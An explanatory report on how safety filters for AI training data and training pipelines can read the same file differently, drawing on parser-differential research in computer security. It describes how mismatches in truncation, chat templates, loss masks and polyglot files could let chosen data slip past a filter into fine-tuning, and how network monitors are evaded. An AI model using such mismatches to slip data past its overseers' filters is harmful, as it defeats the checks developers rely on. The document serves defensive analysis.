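# Mismatches between how safety filters and training pipelines read the same data

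## How a filter and a training pipeline each read a training example

A safety filter for training data is a program or model that decides which data developers may use to train a model. The training pipeline is the software that turns stored data into the batches the model learns from. Both start from the same file, but each uses its own code to open, convert and truncate it, so the text the filter judges can differ from the text the model learns from. Security researchers call this kind of fault a parser differential.

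A language model consists mostly of weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network, and training adjusts them repeatedly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a specific dataset, such as conversations that show how an assistant should answer.

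Filters can act at either stage. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining filter for biology with possible weapons uses. A keyword search first passes documents with fewer than two terms from a blocklist. A classifier, which is a small model, then scores the rest, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. In the last phase of pretraining, the keyword search alone would have removed 9.36% of documents, while the full filter removed 4.96%. The filtered models resisted attempts to train the missing knowledge back in for up to 10,000 steps, which is a good part of why filtering interests people who release model weights. Most leading labs do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). The filtering in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is also basic. It removes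 sexual content and personal data, and the developers leave detectors for individual harms to future work.

A fine-tuning service lets customers train a provider's model on their own data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the procedure: the customer uploads a file, names a base model, starts a job and gets back a customized model. OpenAI is winding this platform down and has closed it to new users. Other services have customers process the data first. Customers of Thinking Machines, an AI company, convert their conversations into token numbers and send them with a weight for each token.

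### One chat on its way into the weights

Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 201* prints a harmless conversation token by token, which makes it a convenient example. The system message is an instruction to answer concisely. The user asks which rodent species lives longest, and the assistant names the naked mole rat, which can live over 30 years. The user then asks how the species lives so long, and the assistant answers in one sentence about hyaluronic acid, stable proteins and DNA repair.

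If the chat is stored in a JSONL file, which holds one record per line, a parser decodes the line's bytes into characters and turns the characters into a record. Here the record is a list of five messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and a content field. The pipeline then selects the fields whose text it will use. This is simple with five plain messages, but records often hold more. For example, the training records for the model Mellum 2 can also include a list of tools and a separate field for reasoning, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

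A chat template converts the list of messages into the single sequence that a model takes in. It adds special tokens, which are reserved markers for structure such as the start of a turn. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two models that descend from the same base model but format chats differently. Templates can also add words. When Thinking Machines renders the single message "Hello!" for the model Kimi K2.6, the result opens with a system message that was not in the record and that introduces the assistant as Kimi.

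Next the tokenizer converts the sequence into tokens, which are numbered pieces of text. Many words are one token, but "rodent" splits into two and "hyaluronic" into three. Some pipelines tokenize the finished string and others tokenize it piece by piece, and the two methods can produce different tokens, as Thinking Machines' *Rendering* points out. In the tutorial's version for the model Qwen3.6, the mole-rat chat is 100 tokens long. Of these, 72 carry the words of the five messages, and the rest are role names, markers, line breaks and an empty pair of tags where the model would otherwise put its reasoning.

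The pipeline then cuts long examples to length. By default, the open-source trainer described in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* keeps the first 1,024 tokens of an example and drops the rest. The mole-rat chat is well under this limit. Since short examples waste space, many pipelines also pack several into one training sequence. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* explains that, depending on the packing strategy, an overlong example may lose its overflow, continue as a separate piece, or end up in a block with unrelated text.

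The last decision concerns which tokens the model should learn to produce. A loss mask settles this token by token. During training the model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the loss measures how poorly it did:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ are the weights, and $m_t$ is the mask, which is 1 or 0. The weight update moves $\theta$ in a direction that lowers $L$. A token with $m_t = 0$ contributes no term of its own to $L$, so the update does not push the model to produce it.

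For the mole-rat chat, Thinking Machines' default sets the mask to 1 only for the final reply, which has 32 tokens, including the marker that closes it. Counting every assistant reply raises the number to 47. By default, Hugging Face's trainer computes the loss over the whole sequence of a chat like this one, including the user's questions. The chat template doesn't determine which tokens count, because it produces a flat sequence without weights. In some formats, the training record can specify this. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes one in which a weight of 0 on an assistant message excludes that message from the loss.

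So one line of a file, unchanged on disk, can teach a model one reply, two replies or the entire conversation.

### The same chat on its way through a filter

NVIDIA publishes data-curation software with a safety filter that runs on Aegis, a language model the company trained to recognize 13 categories of risk. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.aegis* lists the filter's settings in enough detail to trace the chat through it.

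The filter first opens the file with its own reader, which may differ from the training pipeline's parser, so the two can already produce different bytes or records. In several examples in NVIDIA's *Distributed Data Classification*, the reader loads only the fields that the user names. Aegis then classifies a single field, called "text" by default. The mole-rat record has no "text" field, so someone has to write a step that flattens its five messages into one string, and decide whether to include the role names, the system message and the earlier turn. In the training pipeline, the field selection and chat template determine this separately.

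After that, the filter keeps at most 6,000 characters by default. The chat has fewer than 400, so none of it is cut. Long examples can be a problem because the filter counts characters while the pipeline counts tokens. At the mole-rat chat's rate of about five characters per token, 6,000 characters is about 1,200 tokens. That is a little more than the default limit of Hugging Face's trainer and less than 2% of the 65,536 tokens that OpenAI allows in an example for its listed models. These particular products need not be used together, but they illustrate how much two limits can differ when different people set them.

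The filter wraps what remains in its own prompt and tokenizes it with the tokenizer of Llama Guard, the model on which Aegis builds. It doesn't use the target model's template or tokenizer. Aegis generates a short answer, from which the software extracts a label: safe, one of the 13 risk codes, or unknown. If the user has specified which labels to keep, the filter removes rows with other labels. The procedure has no equivalent of the loss mask, so the chat gets one label whether training will use 32 of its tokens or all of them.

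*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) suggests that developers can reuse chatbot guard classifiers offline to clean fine-tuning data. But these classifiers are designed to take input in the form of a live exchange. One NVIDIA safety model, for example, takes a user prompt, a response and a policy, while the mole-rat chat has two prompts and two responses. If the filter judges only the last pair, it covers all 32 tokens that training uses under Thinking Machines' default, but it receives the question "How do they live so long?" without the context that identifies "they". If training uses both replies, the filter also misses 15 of the 47 tokens.

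### When a verdict carries over

A filter's result is valid for training only if the filter checked everything the model learns from, in the same form used in training.

A filter that checks everything the model learns from has to read more than the tokens with a mask of 1. Masked tokens stay in the context $y_{<t}$, and the model learns its replies as continuations of them. When Rathi and Radford filtered medical content token by token, they tested one variant that masked the unwanted tokens but left them in the context, and another that also replaced each with a special token. They included the second because a model that still receives the medical words as context might form useful internal representations of them. Masking therefore reduces what the model learns from a token but may not eliminate it.

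"In the form" has to be interpreted loosely, because the filter has its own prompt and usually its own tokenizer, so the two readings are almost never identical. A difference matters only if it could have changed the filter's verdict. Most differences, such as an extra line break, are harmless. But the verdict might change if half of a document is missing, or if the input no longer shows that a sentence came from the assistant and not from the user.

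When a filter and a training pipeline read different parts of an example, the model may learn from content that the filter never judged, or the filter may reject data for content that has no effect on training. Mellum 2's developers fine-tuned two variants from the same data mix. For the variant that answers directly, they discarded the reasoning field and computed the loss on every assistant turn. For the variant that reasons first, they trained on the reasoning together with the final assistant turn. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* does not pair these runs with any particular safety filter, so the following cases are hypothetical. A filter that reads only the messages would suit the direct variant, but the reasoning variant would learn from reasoning that the filter never judged. Reading every field would fix this for the reasoning variant, but the filter could then reject records for the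 direct variant because of reasoning that the pipeline discards.

Unjudged text is clearly the worse problem for safety. Needless rejections shrink the dataset and may also skew it, for example against long documents. They still matter for design, because the obvious way to reduce unjudged text is to have the filter read more, which makes needless rejections more common.

Both failures differ from an ordinary wrong verdict, where the filter gets the right text and misjudges it. Such verdicts are common. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 documents that a safety classifier had rated severe. The audit confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, source code and safety data sheets. Nothing about these cases suggests that the classifier received a different text from the one in the corpus. A better classifier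 or another threshold would help with these errors, but not with a passage that the filter's reader had cut off before the classifier ran.

Many mismatches are accidental. Fireworks, a company that runs a fine-tuning service, lets customers download a sample of their records as the trainer received them, and its *Debug SFT tokenization* lists common problems in these samples. Expected text may be missing because the software split a row, truncated it or rendered it differently. User messages may count toward the loss because the roles or training settings are wrong, and assistant answers may not count because of a stray weight of 0. Sometimes developers choose an unusual mask deliberately. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained models to imitate users, so they computed the loss on the user's side of each conversation.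 A filter that checked only assistant replies would have missed all the text those models learned to write.

Other mismatches arise because someone looks for them to get data past a filter that would otherwise reject it. A rare mismatch matters more in this case. Suppose the filter misreads one record in a hundred, and one record in a hundred is harmful. If misreading and harmfulness are independent, about one record in ten thousand is both harmful and misread, which a developer might reasonably accept. But someone who knows about the mismatch and chooses the data can make every harmful record one that the filter misreads. A low average error rate is then little reassurance, particularly for a fine-tuning service, whose customers supply the files.

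## Parser differentials in computer security

Security researchers have long studied parser differentials, which *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (Ali and Smith, 2023) defines as cases in which two or more parsers interpret the same input differently. They are dangerous when one program decides whether to trust an input and another uses it.

MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has a broader entry called "interpretation conflict" (*CWE-436*). It covers cases where one product handles inputs or steps differently from a second product and so acts on a mistaken view of the second product's state. According to the entry, the fault lies mainly in proxies, firewalls, anti-virus software and other intermediaries that pass or block traffic based on how they expect the receiver to behave. Version 5.0 of the catalogue, from October 2026, added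 a narrower entry for insufficiently controlled parser differentials. GCVE's *CWE-436 Interpretation Conflict*, a page in a vulnerability database, listed 289 known flaws under the broad entry in autumn 2026. The true number is probably higher, because MITRE asks people to file a flaw under a narrower entry where one fits.

### Early cases and the certificate work

The oldest study that MITRE cites on the subject is a 1998 paper by Ptacek and Newsham on intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for attacks. Operating systems varied widely in how they handled unusual packets, so a detection system could miss what a packet did to a machine that handled it differently.

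In October 2000, *Security Advisory : eXtropia WebStore (web_store.cgi) Directory Traversal Vulnerability* (f0bic, 2000) reported a flaw in a web shopping-cart program. The program checked that the name of a requested file ended in "html" before opening the file. It was written in Perl, which treats a null character (a byte with the value zero) like any other character, so the check covered the whole name. The underlying C function that opened the file treats a null as the end of the name. If a visitor put a null before the final "html", the whole name passed the check, but the function used only the part before the null and could open a file the visitor had no right to read.

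The best-known early work concerns certificates, the signed statements that link a website's name to a cryptographic key. A site's owner sends a request to a certificate authority, which checks that the owner controls the name and then signs the certificate. A visitor's browser compares the name in the certificate with the site's address. The authority and the browser both read the name from a field called the Common Name, and the scheme is safe only if they extract the same name.

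*PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) describes several ways in which certificate authorities and browsers could read different names from the same data. When a certificate request contained more than one Common Name, a convenient function in OpenSSL, a cryptography library that some authorities used, returned only the first. Internet Explorer accepted all of them, and Firefox accepted only the last. An authority could therefore check a name that the applicant owned and sign a certificate that Firefox would accept for a name belonging to someone else. Different programs also handled null characters inside a name differently, as well as unusual encodings of the number that marks a field as a Common Name.

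The researchers had firmer evidence about browsers, which they could test, than about authorities, whose behavior they inferred from open-source programs. Programs such as Wget and OpenLDAP called the same OpenSSL function and used only its first result. OpenSSL's documentation described a safe way to go through all the names, but the researchers found no program that used it.

### Language-theoretic security

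Sassaman and Patterson then looked for a general explanation with Sergey Bratus of Dartmouth College. In their talk *The Science of Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2011) attributed a large share of insecurity to protocols and message formats that nobody can process securely without solving a provably unsolvable problem. Under their programme, known as language-theoretic security or LangSec, developers should define valid input with a simple formal grammar and reject everything that doesn't fit before the rest of the program uses it. Its mission statement, *LangSec*, lists parser differentials as one of four design faults that make software impossible to verify.

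*The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) later extended the list to seven weaknesses. One is differing interpretation, which several of the others help to produce.

| Weakness | Meaning | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing | Checks on the input lie scattered through the code that processes it | A web framework let requests reach files outside the intended folder because a developer forgot one check |
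| Overpowered input handling | The parser can do more than the format requires | A search engine accepted general-purpose scripts as queries |
| Overly complex input language | The format is beyond the class for which algorithms can compare parsers | An image format let the file move the program's writing position |
| Differing interpretations | Two components read the same input differently | Android verified one set of files and installed another |
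| Incomplete specification | The standard leaves cases open | An old encryption protocol didn't state when part of a key could travel in the clear |
| Overloaded field | One field serves two purposes | A field for choosing a key could also signal that no authentication was necessary |
| Permissive processing | The program works on invalid input when it should reject it | The Heartbleed bug, in which a request stated a length greater than its content |

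To test the taxonomy, Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that 35 (74.5%) would not have occurred if the library's design had avoided the seven weaknesses. They attributed 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to the processing of invalid input. Most of the 12 that fell outside the taxonomy concerned cryptography or concurrency. These retrospective judgements, made by people who favour the method, support strict parsing in general but provide little evidence of how common differentials are.

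Parser differentials attracted wider attention in 2020. In *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (Farrow, 2020), Bratus said they had caused a run of recent flaws in web servers, Apple's operating systems and the code-hosting platform GitLab. He thought the field had taken almost a decade to understand why they mattered.

### The simple model and its corrections

Suppose that $L$ is the set of all valid inputs in some format, and that two parsers $P_1$ and $P_2$ both accept every input in $L$. In the simplest model, a differential is an input $w$ for which

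$$w \in L \quad\text{and}\quad P_1(w) \neq P_2(w),$$

where $P_i(w)$ is the parse tree that parser $i$ builds. A parse tree records how the parts of an input nest. For the mole-rat chat it would have the record at the root, a branch for each of the five messages, and a role and a content field on each branch.

In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) applied the model by giving two implementations of one standard the same input in the same state and listing the differences between their parse trees. This method, which they call a parse tree differential attack, produced the certificate findings. Developers can use it just as well to audit their own code. Each difference marks a possible problem, such as a programming mistake or a point the standard leaves to the developer.

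Ali and Smith compared the model with 18 published cases and found that it needed several corrections. The most important concerns the assumption that $w$ is valid, because both parsers often accept an invalid $w$. Apple's iOS, for example, stored app permissions in XML, a text format with tags. A researcher reported in 2020 that several of the system's XML parsers accepted a malformed comment that they should have rejected. One parser ignored the text after the malformed comment, treating it as part of the comment, while another read the same text as data.

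Invalid input often leads to differentials because standards usually define only what valid input means. Each developer who decides to tolerate a malformed input has to invent a meaning for it. Many developers did so on principle, following Postel's law, an old rule of internet engineering: be strict in what you send and liberal in what you accept. Sassaman and colleagues concede that this rule made it easier for systems to work together, but argue that it made parsing less consistent.

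The second correction is that two parsers can build identical trees but interpret them differently, so comparing the trees would not reveal the difference. Ali and Smith therefore suggest also comparing what each program produces from its tree, such as the cleaned-up web address it passes to the next component.

They also revise an older ranking by Sassaman and colleagues, which orders differentials by the number of formats involved. A zeroth-order differential involves one format, and a first-order differential arises when software converts one format into another. This ranking treats data as moving in a straight line through the layers, but in real systems data may go down a layer, back up, and on to a second program before the difference has any effect.

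### Root causes and their counterparts in AI data handling

Ali and Smith sort their cases by root cause, into categories that overlap. They chose cases whose cause they could establish from public information and limited the number in each category, so the survey can't show which causes are most common. None of the cases involves a safety filter for training data. The comparisons with AI below are analogies that show where a fault with the same structure could occur, but they aren't evidence that it does.

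**Programming errors.** Android once had two parsers for application packages, one in Java that verified the signature and one in C++ that extracted the files. Both had to skip a field of variable length to find the start of a file's data. The Java code read the length as a signed number, so a very large value came out negative and the verifier started at the wrong byte. The phone could then verify harmless bytes and install different ones. Loading a stored AI dataset is a similar step, since the program may also use lengths or positions to find each record.

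**Ambiguous delimiters and truncation.** Two parsers can treat the same text as ending in different places. In a 2003 flaw in Internet Explorer, the code that displayed a web address stopped at a null character, while the code that fetched the page read on, so the browser showed the name of one site and loaded another. Ali and Smith describe this pattern as an input $w = w_1w_2$ that one parser reads in full while the other reads only $w_1$. A filter with a lower length limit than the training pipeline is a close analogy, since it reads only $w_1$ of a long document, but it stops because of a setting rather than a character in the text.

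**Layered formats.** A differential in one format can cause another in the format built on top of it. The video-conferencing company Zoom sent chat messages as XML, which consists of characters encoded as bytes. Because of a missing validation check, two parsers handled one kind of invalid byte sequence differently: one read three bytes as a single character, and the other read them as three characters. If a tag boundary fell inside the sequence, the parsers also identified different tags, and the recipient's program could read two messages where the server had read one. Chat data for training passes through similar layers, so a small difference in decoding could likewise change which message a sentence belongs to.

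**Differing canonical forms.** Many programs convert their input to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it, before they compare it with a rule. This helps only if every program uses the same conversion. In a flaw disclosed in 2020 in network equipment from the company F5, a front server decided which web addresses to pass to a server behind it. The front server kept an optional part of the address, but the back server removed that part and simplified the rest, so it used a different address from the one the front server had approved. Text normalization can cause a similar mismatch between a filter and its target model. The filter may convert text to lower case or unify variants of a character before classifying it, while the model's tokenizer may apply other rules or none.

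**Ignored semantics.** At GitLab, a front server rewrote all upload requests of type PUT before they reached the main server. Some web frameworks let a request include a header that overrides its stated type. The front server had no rule for that header, so it forwarded a request of another type unchanged. The main server applied the override and processed the request as a PUT. Both servers had parsed the request into identical trees but gave it different meanings. The weight on an assistant message in OpenAI's chat format could be mishandled in a similar way, because a filter can parse the weight correctly and then ignore it.

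**Duplicate keys.** Formats made of names and values usually assume that each name occurs once, but often don't enforce it. A second Android flaw arose this way. Android packages use the ZIP format, which allows two files with the same name and doesn't specify which one counts. One parser's data structure kept the last entry and the other's returned the first, so the verifier and the installer chose different files. Momot and colleagues report that the remedy eventually included using the same parser for both jobs. In AI data handling, the analogous input is a training record with a duplicate field name.

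A person can be the second parser. When early browsers couldn't verify a certificate, they showed a warning that included the company name from that certificate, and users could easily assume the name had been verified. PDF viewers showed that a document had been both signed and changed, but readers couldn't easily tell which had happened first. Manual review of training data can create a similar mismatch, because a reviewer may read examples in a viewer that applies formatting and hides some characters, while the tokenizer receives the raw text.

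**Ambiguous specifications.** Sometimes no parser is clearly wrong. Whether an email address may have an underscore after the @ sign depends on how a developer combines the specifications for email, domain names and host names. Underscores are allowed in domain names but not in host names. Python's standard email parser accepts such addresses, and some other parsers reject them. Ali and Smith found confused discussions among developers about this, though no attack. Chat records have a similar problem. Providers use different conventions for roles, tools and reasoning, so a filter written for one convention may be applied to data written for another.

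### When two parsers can be proved equivalent

Formal language theory shows when an algorithm could prove that no differentials remain after a developer has fixed all the known ones. The theory treats the set of inputs that a parser accepts as a language, and a grammar is a set of rules that generates exactly those inputs. The linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by how much they can express, and more expressive grammars need more powerful machines to parse them.

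Regular languages, such as dates written as digits and hyphens, are at the bottom of the hierarchy, and a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize them. Deterministic context-free languages also allow nesting to any depth, as in brackets within brackets. A machine that recognizes them needs a stack, which is a memory in which it can reach only the top item, but it never has to guess which rule applies. For context-free languages in general, it may have to guess. Higher levels include languages in which one part of the input governs the form of a distant part.

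Two grammars $G$ and $H$ are weakly equivalent if they generate the same set of strings, written $L(G) = L(H)$. Weak equivalence is decidable for a class of grammars if one algorithm can correctly determine, for every pair in the class, whether the two are equivalent. It is decidable for grammars of regular languages and of deterministic context-free languages, though researchers proved the latter only in 1997. It is undecidable for context-free grammars in general, which is why Momot and colleagues advise designers to keep formats within the deterministic context-free class.

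Undecidability rules out a single method for all pairs of grammars, but somebody may still find a proof for two particular ones. Even when equivalence is decidable, other useful questions may not be. A developer may want to know only whether a filter accepts everything that a pipeline accepts, and not mind if it accepts more. This is containment, $L(G) \subseteq L(H)$, which Sassaman and colleagues note is undecidable even for deterministic context-free grammars.

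Common formats are near the boundary. Momot and colleagues consider JSON simple enough as long as its parts don't depend on one another in complicated ways, but a rule that no name may occur twice is such a dependency. Sassaman and colleagues place formats with length fields outside the context-free class because the value of one part determines the length of another. A length field of fixed size can express only finitely many lengths, so this classification fits the general design of such formats better than it fits any particular format.

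Weak equivalence also misses the point of a differential, which is that both parsers accept the input. Consider two grammars for subtraction, where $n$ stands for any number:

$$G_1:\; E \to E - n \mid n \qquad\qquad G_2:\; E \to n - E \mid n$$

Both grammars generate the same strings, including 8 − 4 − 2, so they are weakly equivalent. But $G_1$ groups this string as (8 − 4) − 2, which is 2, and $G_2$ groups it as 8 − (4 − 2), which is 6. A program's answer would therefore depend on which grammar it used.

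Structural equivalence is the stricter condition that the grammars also build matching trees for every string. As Ali and Smith point out, Paull and Unger proved in 1968 that it is decidable for all context-free grammars, including those for which weak equivalence is not. The method puts brackets around the result of every rule, so that $A \to w$ becomes $A \to [w]$. The string from the example then becomes [[[8] − 4] − 2] under $G_1$ and [8 − [4 − [2]]] under $G_2$. Two grammars are structurally equivalent exactly when their bracketed versions generate the same strings. An algorithm can compare the bracketed languages because they are deterministic, since the brackets mark the grouping that a machine would otherwise have to guess.

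Ali and Smith propose this as a way to look for differentials between two parsers of the same format, and leave its application to future work. The brackets record the shape of a tree but not what its parts mean, so the method would miss the GitLab flaw. It would also flag harmless differences. If one parser builds a list of messages from the left and another from the right, their trees differ even though the finished lists are the same.

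The larger difficulty is that programs rarely contain a grammar to compare. Developers mostly write parsers by hand, mix input checks with other work, and never build a complete parse tree. Ali and Smith found one program that parsed its input by searching for a keyword with grep, a text-search tool. Momot and colleagues describe a parser in the web server Nginx with 57 branching statements and 272 single-character cases in about 2,300 lines of code. Someone would first have to extract a grammar from such code and show that it matched the code's behavior, which no algorithm can do reliably for arbitrary programs.

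In practice, researchers therefore look for differentials by testing. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs, and differential fuzzing compares how two programs respond to the same inputs. In 2020 Bratus said that no effective fuzzing for differentials existed. In 2023 Ali and Smith wrote that grammar-guided fuzzers had found many differentials, though such tools can't show that none remain and tend to miss differences that don't appear in the parse tree.

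The theory is less discouraging for training data than for network software. A web server must handle any request, so its developers need a guarantee over all possible inputs. A dataset is finite and complete before training starts, so its developers can run both the filter's parser and the training pipeline's parser on every record and compare the results. The undecidability results don't rule out this comparison. The developers still have to tell harmless differences from important ones.

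### Why sound components can fail together

Developers usually test a parser against its specification. A differential is a disagreement between two parsers, so it can exist even when each parser passes its own tests. For example, if a web address sets the same parameter first to 1 and then to 123, the standard library of the Go programming language returns 1, while Django, a Python web framework, returns 123. Both behaviours are deliberate and documented, so neither project has a bug to fix. But a system that checks the value with one and acts on it with the other can approve 1 and use 123.

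MITRE's *CWE-435* covers the general case, in which two components behave correctly alone but cause faults when combined. MITRE reserves this entry for products that follow their specifications, but concedes that this is hard to judge where common practice departs from the written standard or no standard exists. MITRE also describes the area as under-studied.

Such faults can persist because no single developer is responsible for them. Kaminsky and colleagues had to divide the repairs for the certificate flaws among browser makers, maintainers of cryptography libraries and certificate authorities, and for several flaws they could say only that a given group would "possibly" have to act. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the faults either. Sassaman and colleagues compare implementations of a standard to dialects whose speakers understand one another well enough in normal conversation. The differences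 matter only when someone looks for an input that two implementations interpret differently.

They consider security monitors a particularly difficult case. A monitor watches the input of a program it protects, and it can recognize an attack only if it processes the input as that program does. Adding a monitor therefore replaces the hard problem of deciding whether an input is safe with the hard problem of making two programs equivalent. For example, several tools that check database queries for attacks used a grammar for standard SQL, the common database language, while the database behind them accepted its own variant. One tool, Dejector, avoided this mismatch by using the database's own grammar, but that made it dependent on one specific version of the database.

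A safety filter is in much the same position as these monitors, but the organization that filters training data can find out what the training pipeline will do with a record, because it usually runs the training too or can at least obtain the code. An intrusion detection system often has to rely on assumptions about how a distant machine will handle a packet.

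## Files, records and messages that two programs read differently

Before a program can work with a file's text, it has to identify the file's format, put its pieces in order and divide the contents into records. A filter and a training pipeline can do any of these steps differently. Most measurements of these differences come from network and web security, where researchers have compared dozens of parsers. Two of the formats they tested, ZIP and JSON, are also common in machine learning.

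### Files that are valid in two formats

A polyglot file is valid in two or more formats, so what it contains depends on the program that opens it. Such files can exist because nothing in a sequence of bytes reliably identifies its format, and a file's name can change or get lost when someone copies the contents. Programs therefore look for a signature, a few fixed bytes that the format requires, and formats differ in where they put it. A Windows program has to start with the letters MZ. heise online's *Archive abysses* explains that ZIP readers traditionally begin at the end of the file. They look there for a closing record that starts with "PK" and follow it to a directory, which gives the position of each item in the archive. Such a reader may never examine the first bytes of the file. JavaScript and some other scripting languages have no required signature.

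File formats also differ in which bytes programs can skip. Many allow comments or padding, and many programs ignore anything after the marked end of the data. If all the bytes one program needs are in areas another program skips, both can open the file without an error and read unrelated contents.

Some overlap between formats is deliberate. Word's .docx documents, Android apps and Java archives are all ZIP files with particular contents, so a program that treats one of them as an ordinary archive isn't wrong. Other ambiguity persists because nobody has settled how the format should be read. In *Fearsome File Formats*, slides from a 2024 CCC talk, Ange Albertini complains that formats lack a reference parser and a set of test files. Some specifications also cost money, and developers don't pay for them.

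Malware scanners usually identify a file's format first and then run only the checks for that format, because running every check on every file would take too long. If the scanner identifies one of a polyglot's formats and the recipient's computer uses the other, the checks cover the wrong contents. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2012 study in which polyglots got past 20 of 36 malware detectors. In a 2020 study, four commercial products detected none of 199 malicious polyglots. Koch and colleagues suspect that those products misidentified the format, but say they can't prove it. They also searched published threat reports between November 2022 and January 2023 and found 15 attacks that used polyglots.

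A pipeline that collects mixed files from the web could have the same problem, because it has to choose a text extractor for each file. Suppose a harmless file is both a PDF of a recipe and a ZIP archive of poems. If the filter extracts text from PDFs and the training pipeline unpacks archives, the filter approves the file based on the recipe, but the model trains on the poems. A fine-tuning service that accepts only JSONL is less exposed, because its filter and trainer both assume the file is JSONL.

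### How well tools recognize polyglots

To train a detector, Koch and colleagues wrote a program that combines harmless files in the ways they had found in real attacks. They don't plan to publish the program. Their dataset has 32 types of polyglot. The training set contains about 1.15 million polyglots and 25,000 ordinary files, and the test set contains 213,109 polyglots and 9,975 ordinary files.

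Their detector, PolyConv, is a neural network that works on a file's raw bytes. They adapted it from MalConv, an existing malware detector, and reduced the stretch of bytes that it examines at a time from 512 to 16 so that it could pick up a short script inside a large file. One version decides whether a file is a polyglot, and another lists all the formats in it. The researchers compared both with existing identification tools using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged files that really are polyglots) with recall (the share of polyglots that the tool flags):

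$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Task | PolyConv | Best existing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a file is a polyglot | 99.20% | 93.32% |
| List all formats in the file | 99.47% | 83.74% |

The existing tools mostly failed by missing polyglots. High scores in the first row are easy to reach, because more than 95% of the test files were polyglots. A tool that flagged every file would have had a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 100%, giving an F1 score of 97.7%, well above that of the best existing tool. PolyConv's F1 score of 99.20% is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 3,400 false alarms among the 9,975 ordinary files. Someone cleaning a web crawl, in which nearly every file is ordinary, would need to measure the false-alarm rate before relying on the detector.

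PolyConv may also perform worse on formats absent from its training data, such as those of Microsoft Office, and it reads a file only up to a maximum size.

Google's Magika is a more widely used format detector. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Magika*, trained it on 24 million files to distinguish 113 types, and a later version supports more than 200. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, so it can process a very large file as quickly as a small one. Its average F1 score on 1.2 million test files was 99%, while the best older tool scored 88%, counting only the types it supported. Gmail uses Magika to decide which scanner should check an attachment, and some developers have asked about using it to validate datasets.

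Magika outputs a single type for each file. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that polyglots have more than one correct answer, and they leave accuracy on such files to future work. The 99% therefore applies to files with one format. For those, Magika could remove many accidental differences. Older tools disagree widely even on plain JSON, for which the standard Unix tool `file` had an F1 score of 98% and TrID had 9%. A filter and a pipeline that used these two tools could send an ordinary JSON file to different parsers.

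Another approach is to rewrite the file so that only one set of contents remains. Koch and colleagues built a tool that opens each image file with a standard image library and saves only the picture, without metadata, to a new file. They tried it on 392 image polyglots and confirmed by inspection that it had removed the second file from every one. Rules that searched image files for extra content had found only 82% of polyglots. Rewriting probably did better because it doesn't depend on recognizing the extra content. It helps a training pipeline only if the filter and the trainer both use the new file.

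### Network fragments and web requests

Two programs that agree on the format can still assemble the data differently. Internet protocols split a long message into pieces, which the receiving computer puts back together. Each piece is labeled with its position in the message, and pieces can overlap. For example, one piece might carry "mole" for positions 1 to 4 and a later piece "ldy" for positions 3 to 5. A computer that keeps the older data where they overlap gets "moley", and one that keeps the newer data gets "moldy". A third might discard both pieces. The original standards for IPv4 and TCP, two of the internet's main protocols, don't forbid overlaps or specify which data to keep.

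An intrusion detection system checks a copy of network traffic while the original goes to the host, and the two may read it differently. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that the host may run different software, sit at a different point on the network, or have run out of memory and dropped a packet. They described two resulting failures: insertion, where the detection system accepts data that the host rejects, and evasion, where the host accepts data that the detection system misses. They tested four of the most popular products, and all were vulnerable to both.

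For a training filter, evasion would mean that the model trains on text the filter never judged, and insertion would usually mean that the filter needlessly rejects a document because of text the pipeline would discard. On a network, insertion can also hide an attack, because the extra data can break up the pattern the monitor is meant to detect. A classifier that scores a whole document could have a similar problem if text that the pipeline discards lowers the score.

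The fault has lasted for more than 25 years. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, found that two pieces of data can overlap in nine ways. They tested all nine on recent versions of Windows, Linux, BSD systems and Solaris, and then on three widely used monitors. Nine overlaps and four system families make 36 combinations, and the table shows the share in which a monitor assembled the data differently from the host.

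| Monitor | IPv4 | IPv6 | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | 11% | 17% | 3% |
| Suricata | 22% | 25% | 3% |
| Zeek | 25% | 78% | 31% |

Snort and Suricata let an administrator assign each host a set of assembly rules that imitates its operating system, while Zeek applies the same rules to every host. Imitation helps, but someone has to keep it up to date. The rules in Snort and Suricata come from tests published in 2005 and 2007, and Windows and Linux have since changed how they handle IPv4 overlaps. Administrators also have to record which system runs at which address, and both may change often.

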